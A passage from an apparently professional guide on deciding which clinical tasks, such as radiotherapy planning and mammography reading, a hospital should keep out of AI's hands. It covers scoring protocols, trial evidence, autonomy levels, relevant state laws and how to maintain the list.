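"Radiotherapy planning" is too broad to be a single entry on the list. It includes outlining the healthy organs, outlining the tumour, choosing the dose, drafting the plan, checking it against dose limits, approving it and explaining it to the patient. Some of these steps need dividing again by type of patient, because drafting a first plan for a common cancer differs greatly from drafting a re-irradiation plan. Safavi-Naini and colleagues offer five headings for dividing clinical work: the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the professional's role and the task. Using all five everywhere would make the list unmanageable. A department can stop dividing once every case under an entry would get the same answers to the questions below.

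**How serious would an error be, and could anyone reverse it?** Too much radiation to the spinal cord can cause permanent damage, but a colleague can correct a badly drawn outline before treatment starts. The department should count omissions as well as wrong actions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases based on real requests for specialist advice. In more than 80% of the potentially severe errors, the AI had failed to recommend something.

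**Can a person check the output?** An endoscopist can check a box that AI has drawn on the screen by looking at what is inside it. Sánchez suggests that a diagnosis written in fluent prose is much harder to check, because checking it takes about as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. Citations do not solve this problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they resisted the AI's wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it had none.

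Findings that the AI misses are harder still to check, since there is nothing on the screen to question. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that had missed them. Other failures don't show in any single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning model that missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes when outsiders tested it. A doctor who sees one alert at a time could not have known this, so the department needs to check the tool's overall results as well as individual outputs.

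**Must staff do the task when the AI is down?** That depends on how long the work can wait. A routine plan can often wait a day, but a patient whose tumour is pressing on the spinal cord may need treatment within hours.

No published estimate of how quickly the skill fades is reliable enough to use, so the department has to measure this by repeatedly testing its own clinicians without AI.

**Do trainees need the task?** In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) consider it a greater long-term threat for trainees never to learn a skill than for experienced doctors to lose one. They also argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once AI does a task entirely by itself. The Polish colonoscopy results are evidence against this second claim, because those doctors found fewer adenomas after working with a tool that only assisted them. If the department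 is concerned only about trainees, it can restrict AI for them and let everyone else use it.

When the human relationship is part of the care, a person should hold the conversation, though AI could still prepare the notes. Automating the paperwork will not by itself give patients more time with a doctor. Sparrow and Hatherley expect that hospitals may use the time saved to see more patients, so a department that wants longer conversations has to schedule time for them.

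The six answers should be considered separately rather than added up, because they call for different remedies. A serious error that nobody can reliably catch is enough alone to justify keeping the task manual. If staff are losing a skill they need in an outage, they should practice it, and the task should be kept manual only if practice fails to maintain the skill. If none of the questions raises a concern, the task does not belong on the list.

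### The five-gate protocol

*When Not to Automate*, the July 2026 protocol from Santander's AI laboratory, puts similar questions in a fixed order. A firm scores a job role from 0 to 1 on each of four risks and stops at the first gate the role fails.

| Gate | The role passes if | Outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a benefit of at least 15% | Preserve |
| Loss of tacit knowledge | Risk is below 0.70 | Preserve |
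| Loss of resilience | Risk is below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Exposure to regulation | Risk is below 0.70 | Hybrid |
| Loss of trust and morale | Risk is below 0.70 | Augment |
| Final check on all four risks | Weighted average is below 0.60 | Hybrid |

"Preserve" means that a person keeps the role. "Augment" means that AI assists and a person decides, and "hybrid" means that AI does the work under a person's supervision. A role that passes every check gets the fourth outcome, "automate", and the firm reviews it every quarter. The final check uses the average score to catch roles with several moderate risks. A role that scored 0.65 on all four would pass every individual gate but fail the average.

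Rodríguez Arias and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with examples from office work. Invoice entry passes every gate. Deciding what to do when computer systems break down stays with people because there is no manual fallback and the firm can tolerate only an hour's interruption. Coaching for managers is classed as "augment" because the managers expect to talk to a person.

A hospital would need to change the net-benefit gate to measure patients' outcomes. By default, the gate measures cost savings, although a firm may include better quality if it can put an auditable figure on it. A role is also "preserved" if it fails this gate only because the software would save too little money. That is a reason not to buy the software, but it does not justify putting the role on a do-not-automate list.

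The protocol also includes drift rates, which are guesses at how much each risk will change in a year:

| Risk | Change per year | Assumed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of tacit knowledge | +0.03 | Staff see fewer routine cases and lose judgment |
| Loss of resilience | −0.02 | AI becomes more reliable |
| Exposure to regulation | +0.05 | More laws require human oversight |
| Loss of trust and morale | 0 | Trust changes slowly |

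The firm projects each score one, three and five years ahead. A role with a regulatory risk of 0.62 passes today, but its score would reach 0.77 in three years, so the firm could automate it now and set a date to review the decision. A role that fails on resilience with a score of 0.75 would drop to 0.69 in three years, so the firm would keep it manual and review it then.

The assumption that resilience risk will fall is the least convincing of these for a hospital. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues expect manual fallbacks to limit the risk if staff actively maintain them, but the risk should rise if staff stop practising because the AI rarely fails. None of the rates comes from long-term data, and the laboratory's software does not yet calculate the projections.

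A department that decides task by task might have good reasons to automate each step of planning and then find that nobody can make a whole plan. The protocol therefore also gives a warning when automated steps take up 80% or more of the time in a process, unless regulation requires a person at any step. A hospital should leave this exception out, because a doctor's compulsory signature would cancel the warning even if nobody in the department could still draft a plan.

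### Scoring two treatment plans

The formula for tacit-knowledge risk, with the bank's symbols, is:

risk = 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3·IR + 0.3·CM

Each symbol stands for a rating between 0 and 1:

- **κ (kappa), codifiability:** how far written rules can capture the work, judging by how much expertise it needs, how often exceptions arise and how good the documentation is.
- **IR, irreversibility:** how hard it would be to rebuild the knowledge. It rises with the experience and training required, and when only a few people have the knowledge. It does not measure whether harm to a patient is reversible.
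- **CM, criticality:** how serious an error would be and how many other tasks depend on the work.

In an invented comparison, a complex re-irradiation plan has a κ of 0.2 because few written rules cover it, an IR of 0.8 because it needs long experience, and a CM of 0.9 because it leaves little room for error. The routine plan in this comparison has a κ of 0.8, an IR of 0.4 and a CM of 0.6.

Re-irradiation: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83

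Routine: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38

The re-irradiation plan is above the 0.70 threshold, so it stays manual. The routine plan passes this gate but would still have to pass the others.

The weights are only the bank laboratory's expert judgment, but the re-irradiation plan scores higher than the routine plan whatever weights are used. Because the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of 1 − κ, IR and CM, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of the three. That range is 0.8 to 0.9 for the re-irradiation plan and 0.2 to 0.6 for the routine plan.

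The weights matter for intermediate cases. A plan with a κ of 0.5, an IR of 0.6 and a CM of 0.9 scores 0.65 and passes. If the department weighted criticality at 0.5 and cut codifiability to 0.2, the same plan would score 0.73 and stay manual. With three equal weights, it would score 0.67 and pass. A committee most needs help with these cases, but the formula's result depends mostly on the weights the committee assumed.

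Different ratings can change the result even for the clear cases. If a second planner judged that written rules could capture a little over half of re-irradiation planning (κ = 0.55), the score would fall from 0.83 to 0.69 and the plan would pass. The laboratory has not measured how often two raters agree. A department that uses the formula should have two people score each task separately and discuss any large difference before calculating the score.

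The formula also does not account for how well the AI performs, so an excellent planning system and a poor one would get the same tacit-knowledge score. Because the firm stops at the first failed gate, no benefit to patients could outweigh a score of 0.83.

### What manual work can cost patients

This is a serious omission, because patients can get worse care when a department keeps a task manual. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to screening with AI. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

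Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave the all-clear to the same share of healthy women (98.5%). Slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not worse. Sánchez also cites an earlier analysis of the trial, in which radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it.

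At those rates, a programme that screened 50,000 women a year without AI would find about 70 fewer cancers at screening. Some of the 70 might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. Even so, a department would need a very good reason to accept that loss to maintain its radiologists' skills. According to ecancer, the researchers think their results could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short.

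The trial's results are strong evidence against banning AI from mammography. However, a radiologist still read every scan, so the results are compatible with a list entry that requires at least one radiologist to read each mammogram. That entry would need support from other evidence, some of which weighs against it. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women across five screening services, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

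AI assistance has also helped in other kinds of imaging. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pools 20 datasets in which physicians working alone caught 73% of fractures. AI help raised that share by 13 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

Written medical advice may be worse with a human decision-maker than when the AI works alone. Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write management plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. AI help improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations that the AI had made, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. *RareLens* (2026) found the same pattern for rare diseases. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the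 better of the two alone. When the AI alone was better than the person, the combination tended to do worse than the AI.

An expert also isn't always available as an alternative to AI. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. If patients wait months for a specialist, a rule that only a specialist may give advice can leave them without any until then.

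These comparisons are limited because they score written answers, not patients' health. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that many scoring systems penalise an omission more than an unnecessary test. An AI can list every possible test without consequences for itself, whereas a physician has to spread tests over several visits and ration referrals. Removing the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study would also have lost their contributions, because their plans combined with all of the AI's recommendations would have outperformed either alone.

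Anyone who wants to list a task that AI does better should therefore have to justify it, though the evidence does not show that departments should hand over decisions wherever an AI scores higher on a test. Manual work done to preserve a skill mainly helps future patients, while any harm falls on the patient being treated today. The department should estimate that harm, for instance in missed cancers per year, and consider whether staff could keep the skill in some other way.

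### When practice or a first reading is better than a ban

AI-off practice is the better choice when AI helps patients but staff must be able to manage without it. Radiologists could read a set of old mammograms every few months and then see which cancers they had missed. No patient would get a worse reading. If staff must practise on current patients, they can run the AI afterwards, before anyone acts on the result.

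Having the clinician record a reading before seeing the AI's output suits tasks in which a person can form an opinion quickly and tends to make different mistakes from the AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows the kind of error this might prevent. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI support. With AI they raised far fewer false alarms, but their detection rate fell from 81% to 75%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found only 16 they had missed without it. The set contained a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening does, so the size of the effect would differ in practice. With a first reading on record, the department could at least see when a radiologist had found a cancer and then changed their mind.

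Duke University researchers reached a similar conclusion about a tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds on brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms. One of the researchers recommends in TIME that radiologists read the scan carefully before using the tool as a second opinion.

The AI's opinion has to be independent as well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested having the AI give its opinion before the clinician and after. The 70 clinicians scored 85% and 82% in the two orders, and 75% with their usual resources. When the AI went second, it could see the clinician's view and tended to repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News'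 *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A department that wants two independent opinions should therefore collect both before showing either one to the clinician or the AI.

Radiologists have already tested a manual first reading in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged them. The researchers found that this approach worked better than conventional reading.

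A full first reading takes as much human time as working without AI. That may be acceptable for a scan, but drafting every radiotherapy plan by hand before looking at the software's version would defeat the purpose of the software. A department could instead draft one plan in ten by hand. Much of the saving in Swedish-style screening comes from using one radiologist instead of two, so the remaining radiologist could read each scan before seeing the AI's marks without losing that saving, though the trial did not test this. The human should not always go first. *RareLens* cites work in which collaboration went well when the model first gathered and organised the information and the clinician then reviewed it.

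A ban remains the right choice when an error could do serious harm and nobody could reliably catch it, when the AI has not passed a test on the patients concerned, or when the human contact is itself the care. A cancer service that applied all this might reach decisions like these:

| Task | Main consideration | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting complex re-irradiation plans | Severe harm that is hard to spot in a finished plan | List it |
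| Drafting routine plans | Staff must cope with an outage | Use AI, with regular practice on old cases |
| Reading screening mammograms | AI finds more cancers, but can sway the reader | Use AI after a human first reading |
| Outlining healthy organs | Trainees need to learn anatomy | Restrict AI for trainees only |
| Telling a patient that cancer has returned | The conversation is part of the care | List it, but let AI help with preparation |

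## Writing the list and keeping it current

A cancer service that decides to keep complex re-irradiation planning manual has to turn that decision into a rule people can follow. "No AI for complex re-irradiation" is too vague. A dosimetrist would not know which patients count as complex, whether the ban covers the software that outlines healthy organs, or whom to ask if the only qualified planner is ill. The planning system could not apply the ban, because it cannot identify a complex case.

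### What each entry needs

An entry should state the task and patients it covers, what AI may still do, and why the task is listed, with supporting evidence. It also needs an owner, the exceptions someone may grant, a review date and a condition for removal.

The hardest part of writing the list is describing which patients it covers. The radiotherapy group in one of Ehsan and colleagues' workshops wanted a list for complex cases, but two planners could easily disagree about which cases those are. It is better to use a fact already in the patient's record, such as whether the new treatment area overlaps an earlier one. A department can test its wording by having two planners separately sort the same 20 old cases. A precise patient group is just as useful for giving AI more freedom. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes letting AI act alone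 on a defined subset of cases while it only assists clinicians with the rest.

Hospitals in Utah may soon have to write down much of this. The state posted a draft law in November 2026 that would make a hospital answer six questions about every AI tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The hospital would have to state which version is running, how independently it acts and which patients it is used on. It would also have to say who may act on the output and when a clinician must review or overrule it, who hears about failures, and who answers legal claims. Unlike these answers, a list entry describes a task rather than a tool, so an entry on drafting plans would still apply after the hospital changed suppliers.

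### Stating a limit instead of a ban

Few tasks need a complete ban on AI. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels, which a department can use to state how much the software may do.

| Level | Name | Example: a patient's blood-pressure medicine |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | AI displays recent readings and the current dose |
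| A1 | Advisory decision support | AI suggests a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | AI prepares the prescription, and a doctor approves it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | AI sends the prescription itself, within limits set by the hospital |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | AI manages the dose over months, changing its approach as the patient responds |

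From A2 upwards, the software prepares actions that are ready to carry out, so a careless click can turn a software error into treatment. Liu and Liu therefore require a person to give explicit, informed approval in each case at A2. At A3, nobody has to approve individual cases.

Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action in the workflow where staff use it, so a single product can work at several levels. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes software for kidney care that might write notes, sort messages, prompt treatment and coordinate referrals. A hospital could let it send appointment reminders on its own (A3) but only suggest changes to a patient's dialysis (A1).

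A hospital may also call a tool A2 when it really works at A3. Utah's draft law is useful here because it lists five arrangements that would not count as meaningful review, as Nonalgorithmic reports:

- reviewing some outputs but not others
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- verifying that the software ran, or that someone filled in the form, and nothing more
- letting each output take effect by default unless a clinician intervenes
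- leaving the clinician too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output

If a tool requires a doctor to approve 200 prescriptions in an hour, the doctor has 18 seconds for each. The department should treat that tool as A3, whatever the supplier calls it.

Liu and Liu suggest recording these limits in an "automation scope of practice", which sets out what the AI may do and under what conditions. The term comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. A companion document, the autonomy safety case, links each permission to evidence from where staff use the tool and to the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital withholds the action, moves it to a lower level or suspends it. The do-not-automate list can be the strictest part of the scope of practice, so the hospital doesn't have to keep a separate list that might contradict it.

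*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts tasks into four tiers instead. Tier 0 contains tasks that a physician must not delegate, such as final diagnosis and chemotherapy dosing. Tier 1 covers drafting and summarising, tier 2 covers supervised analysis such as flagging drug interactions, and tier 3 covers actions under fixed rules, such as scheduling follow-up. The tier numbers do not correspond to A0 to A4. For example, AI may still offer options for a tier 0 task, which would put that task at A1. A hospital should therefore choose one system and keep to it.

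Nobody has yet shown that either scheme improves care. Liu and Liu want independent tests of whether people classify the same tool the same way, and disagreements seem likely. One person might put RadPlan's drafts at A1 because they are suggestions, while another might choose A2 because a finished plan needs only a doctor's approval. A department can avoid this disagreement by writing the limit in plain words and adding the level as a label.

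### A complete entry

This invented entry applies the levels to re-irradiation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and patients | Drafting the dose plan for any patient whose new treatment area overlaps one that has already had radiation. If the treatment history is unknown, treat the patient as covered. |
| What AI may still do | Display earlier doses (A0). Outline healthy organs for a clinician to correct (A1). Check the plan against dose limits after the dosimetrist has saved a complete version (A1). It may not draft or suggest a plan before then. |
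| Reason for listing | An overdose to the spinal cord can cause permanent damage, and reviewers may not notice it in a finished plan. |
| Evidence | Local test of software version 4.2, November 2026. In 40 past cases, five drafts exceeded the combined limit for the cord. Each of three reviewers missed at least one of the five. |
| Owner | Lead physicist for planning. Deputy: head dosimetrist. |
| Permitted exceptions | Up to 14 days if no qualified planner is available and patients can neither wait nor transfer. The head of department and the owner must both agree. A second physicist recalculates the combined dose for every plan. |
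| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier after any event on the review list. |
| Condition for removal | A new version drafts 100 past cases with no plan above the combined limit. AI drafting then returns at A2, with a second physicist checking the first 50 patients' plans. |

The planning system can apply this entry if staff have to fill in a field on whether the patient has had earlier radiation before they open a new plan. An answer of "yes" or "unknown" would then switch off the drafting function. Without that field, each dosimetrist has to remember the rule.

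The entry gives only one reason, so the owner will know when it no longer applies. Practice at working without AI during outages is separate and should continue after the entry is removed.

If a removal test finds no failures in *n* cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 100 cases without a failure, drafts could therefore still be unsafe for up to about 3% of patients, which is why the entry adds a period of double checking. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a failure. A service that sees 40 such patients a year would need more than seven years to collect them, so it would do better to pool cases with other hospitals.

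### Listing forbidden or permitted tasks

A do-not-automate list allows any use of AI that nobody has thought to forbid, whereas a list of permitted tasks makes each new use wait until someone approves it.

Utah's prescription-renewal programme uses a list of permitted medicines. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and cholesterol (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The system excludes all others, so nobody has to predict which drugs would be dangerous or add each new one to a list of exclusions. Doctronic may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026).

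The programme gives the AI more freedom in stages. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. If the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after the first 250 requests and about 0.24% after all 1,250.

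Progress has been slow. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. At most one group of medicines could have reached 1,250 requests by then. The company reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, but an agreement rate does not show how serious the disagreements in the other 3% were. A hospital that copies the staged approach should set the number of cases for each stage according to the harm an error could cause, and should expect rare tasks to stay under review for years.

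Permitted lists have a drawback too, because patients have to wait for someone to approve each use, even of tools as helpful as AI in breast screening. A hospital could therefore use a permitted list for AI that acts without approval in each case (A3 and A4), and a do-not-automate list for AI that informs, advises or prepares actions for approval (A0 to A2). Utah's draft law makes a similar distinction. It would require a temporary agreement with the state for systems that act before a clinician's review, but not for assistive tools.

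### Tasks the law already reserves to people

California's AB 1979, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. It does not list specific tasks. These providers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians can still use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care.

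A hospital must check other laws to find out which functions need a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human being may practise medicine in the state, including diagnosing and treating patients. AB 1979 does not define "independently". The most natural reading is that the bill rules out A3 and A4 for licensed work and leaves A0 to A2 open, provided the clinician's review is real.

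On that reading, AI could draft a re-irradiation plan in California as long as a radiation oncologist properly examined and approved it. The invented entry is stricter than the law, so a department that adopted it should not tell staff that the law requires it. In another respect, the law is stricter than the five levels. If an unlicensed assistant changed a patient's insulin dose because AI recommended it, the clinic could be breaking the law even though a person carried out every step.

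The statute exempts trainees who use a tool in a supervised course. It also exempts documentation and communication that need no professional judgment, such as reminders. An earlier version was much closer to a do-not-automate list. National Nurses United described it in March as a ban on using AI for work that requires professional judgment, including assessments, diagnoses, patient hand-offs and clinical documentation. The California Hospital Association objected. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) cited AI's value in early cancer detection, warnings about deteriorating patients and documentation. The association became neutral after amendments, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Broad words can cause the same problem in a hospital's own list. Banning AI from "documentation" would stop it from tidying a clinic letter as well as from writing the clinical assessment in it.

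Illinois has gone further for psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or holding therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may help with scheduling, billing and records, but it may write a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. California's legislature passed a bill on AI in mental health care, SB 903, that would have let AI score a questionnaire but required professional judgment to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it would have required professionals to approve routine screening decisions directly.

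Other laws concern insurers' refusals to pay for care. Washington's SB 5395 prohibits insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care in prior authorization decisions, and only a qualified health professional may make the final refusal. Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to use independent medical judgment in these decisions, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. A hospital needs entries for these laws only if it runs a health plan or makes coverage decisions for one.

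Entries that come from the law should cite the statute and allow no local exceptions. They should be removed only if the law changes, even if test results improve. The hospital's lawyers should check them whenever the legislature amends the statute, because an entry that misstates the law may forbid something useful or permit something illegal.

### Who reviews the entries, and when

Pan and colleagues recommend that the committee that approves AI in a hospital include clinical leaders, specialists in the work, and people from informatics, quality and safety, and legal or compliance. Five people may be enough for a single department's list: the owner, someone who does the task every week, a trainee, someone from IT who sees the update notices, and someone from patient safety. A lawyer can join when an entry depends on a statute.

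Utah's programme shows what can happen when practitioners are left out. A board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees it (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The head of the state's medical licensing board said its members learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of the board's 14 members later signed a letter of objection (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*). If the state had consulted them first, they might still have objected, but it would have heard their concerns about side effects and drug interactions before patients began using the service.

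How often an entry needs review depends on the reason for it. Six months is a sensible interval for an entry made because the AI performs badly, since a new version could perform better. An entry based on what patients prefer can wait a few years. Some events should prompt an earlier review.

| Event | What the owner checks | Rule until the review is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | Was the limit too loose, too strict or ignored? | If AI contributed to the harm, move it down a level or switch it off |
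| Software update | Do the old test results still apply? | Keep the limit and leave new features off |
| New evidence | Do the study's patients and tool resemble the department's own? | Keep the limit |
| Loss of trained staff | Can enough people still do the task by hand? | Arrange cover or grant a list exception |
| Outage | Did staff cope, and how long did patients wait? | Keep the limit and schedule practice |

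Incidents in manual work count as well. If a radiologist working without AI misses a fracture that the software would probably have found, the owner should ask whether the do-not-automate entry caused the harm.

Software updates are the easiest events to miss, because they can add AI features that nobody decided to buy. For example, an update could let a planning system that previously only checked doses draft plans as well. From January 2027, California's SB 503 will require developers to document a tool's intended uses, testing and known risks of bias, and to provide the documentation again after material updates, according to Reed Smith. But from 28 December 2026, federal rules will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Hospitals should therefore write contracts that require advance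 notice of new AI features and ask for those features to be switched off by default. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some hospitals already plan how to switch off an AI tool before they launch it.

An entry can also stay on the list after the reason for it is gone. In MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* (2026), informatics leaders at NYU Langone Health predict that AI will adjust blood-pressure medicines and screen for diabetic eye disease without human oversight within about five years. They may be wrong about the date, but a department that lists either task today because the AI performs poorly should expect to retest the AI several times in that period.

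Whether an entry lapses when its review is overdue should depend on why it was listed. An entry that protects patients from serious harm should stay in force while the head of department sets a new review date within 30 days, because letting it lapse would allow a dangerous task to be automated. An entry that exists mainly because staff enjoy the work can lapse, so that a missed review doesn't prolong a harmful ban.

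To retire an entry, the owner shows that the condition for removal has been met, and the group decides which level of AI to allow next. The department keeps the old entry with its dates and the reason for removal, because someone investigating an earlier case will need to know which rule applied at the time. Bruce's (2026) report in *AMA* on the American Medical Association's October framework describes the principle that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. A department that follows this principle should not retire an entry just because the supplier has released a new version.

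A group of five that spends half an hour on each of 12 entries twice a year uses 60 hours of staff time a year. Pan and colleagues warn that a living table needs version control and coordination, and they recommend using shared templates and reviewing the riskiest tasks first. A short list is easier to maintain, which is another reason to use AI-off practice where a ban is unnecessary.

### Recording list exceptions

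Utah's agreement with Doctronic resembles a list exception on a larger scale. It lasts 12 months, according to the text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that granting such an agreement requires the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. The office can also reconsider the terms while the agreement is running. In May, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

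A hospital can use the same features on a smaller scale. The log should record which entry the exception applies to, who asked for it and why, which two people agreed, when it starts and ends, which patients it covers and what extra checks apply. At the end, the owner adds how many patients were treated under it and whether anything went wrong. For example:

*Re-irradiation planning. Requested by the head dosimetrist because the only qualified planner is ill. Approved by the head of department and lead physicist, 3 to 16 March. AI may draft plans for patients who cannot wait or transfer. A second physicist recalculates every combined dose. Result: four plans, one corrected before treatment.*

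The software permission should expire on the same date as the exception. Otherwise staff may keep using the drafting function after the planner returns, and the exception will become routine.

In an emergency, such as a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, there may be no time to find two people, and the patient should not have to wait for a committee. The on-call radiation oncologist could grant an exception for that patient alone, and the owner would review it on the next working day. Pan and colleagues accept that urgent care sometimes requires acting before review, but they warn that staff may overuse or underuse emergency routes.

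Repeated exceptions are a reason to review the entry. If the department grants three in a year because the same planner is away, it needs to train another planner. If the AI drafts are safe every time, that is useful evidence for removing the entry, although a handful of plans is far too few to decide it.

### What older safety lists teach

Hospitals have long experience with lists of high-alert medications, which are drugs such as insulin and opioids that can do serious harm when someone makes a mistake with them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, publishes such lists and updates them using error reports, published research and the views of practitioners. In a 2013 newsletter article, *Your High-Alert Medication List—Relatively Useless Without Associated Risk-Reduction Strategies*, the institute warned that naming the drugs achieves little unless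 hospitals also change how staff store, prescribe, prepare or check them.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced a "Do Not Use" list of abbreviations in 2004. Its entries are easy to apply because each one gives an exact form and a replacement. Staff must write "unit" instead of "U", because a reader can mistake the "U" for a zero and read 10 units as 100. The list also bans the zero in "1.0 mg", since a reader who overlooks the decimal point would give ten times the dose. It allows the zero in laboratory results, where it shows how precise a measurement is.

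Even so, people kept using the banned abbreviations after the list was published. *The Impact of Abbreviations on Patient Safety* (Brunetti, Santell and Hicks, 2007) examined medication errors that hospitals reported from 2004 to 2006. Nearly 30,000 involved abbreviations, and 43% of those involved "qd" for "once daily", which was on the banned list. The reports were voluntary, so they don't show what share of prescriptions broke the rule.

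Software can help, depending on what it makes people do. In *A randomized controlled trial of computerized alerts to reduce unapproved medication abbreviation use* (2011), Myers, Gojraty and colleagues assigned 59 physicians to one of three versions of an electronic note-writing program. One made them correct a banned abbreviation themselves, another corrected it automatically, and the third gave no alert. The researchers then counted banned abbreviations in handwritten notes, where no software could intervene. Use fell in all three groups, but most among those who had to correct abbreviations themselves, even though their knowledge of which ones were banned did not improve.

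This suggests building do-not-automate rules into the planning system instead of relying on a policy document or an annual lecture. When a dosimetrist opens a re-irradiation case, the system could switch off AI drafting and display one line: "Plan by hand: AI drafts have exceeded the combined cord limit." The explanation matters because the physicians in the trial changed their habits without learning the list. A dosimetrist who has only seen a greyed-out button may not realise that the same danger applies when a new product can draft the plan.

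## When to require a reason for an override

When a clinician rejects an AI suggestion on a task that is not on the do-not-automate list, the hospital can ask for a reason or accept the override without one. Requiring a reason may make clinicians reconsider hasty overrides, and it lets colleagues see what happened. But it also makes overriding more trouble than accepting, so clinicians may override less often.

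Whether fewer overrides would help patients depends on whether the clinician or the AI was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI whose advice was correct 75% of the time. Overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A rule that deterred ten of those overrides at random would have prevented about seven human errors and left about three AI errors uncorrected. That would be a net benefit if all errors were equally harmful, but in radiotherapy they may not be. Accepting a bad draft may injure a patient's spinal cord, while rejecting a good one may take up a dosimetrist's afternoon.

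A useful rule for requiring override reasons would help clinicians tell good AI suggestions from bad ones, which is harder than changing how often they agree with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the conditions tested affected how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected the AI's mistakes.

### The antibiotic trial

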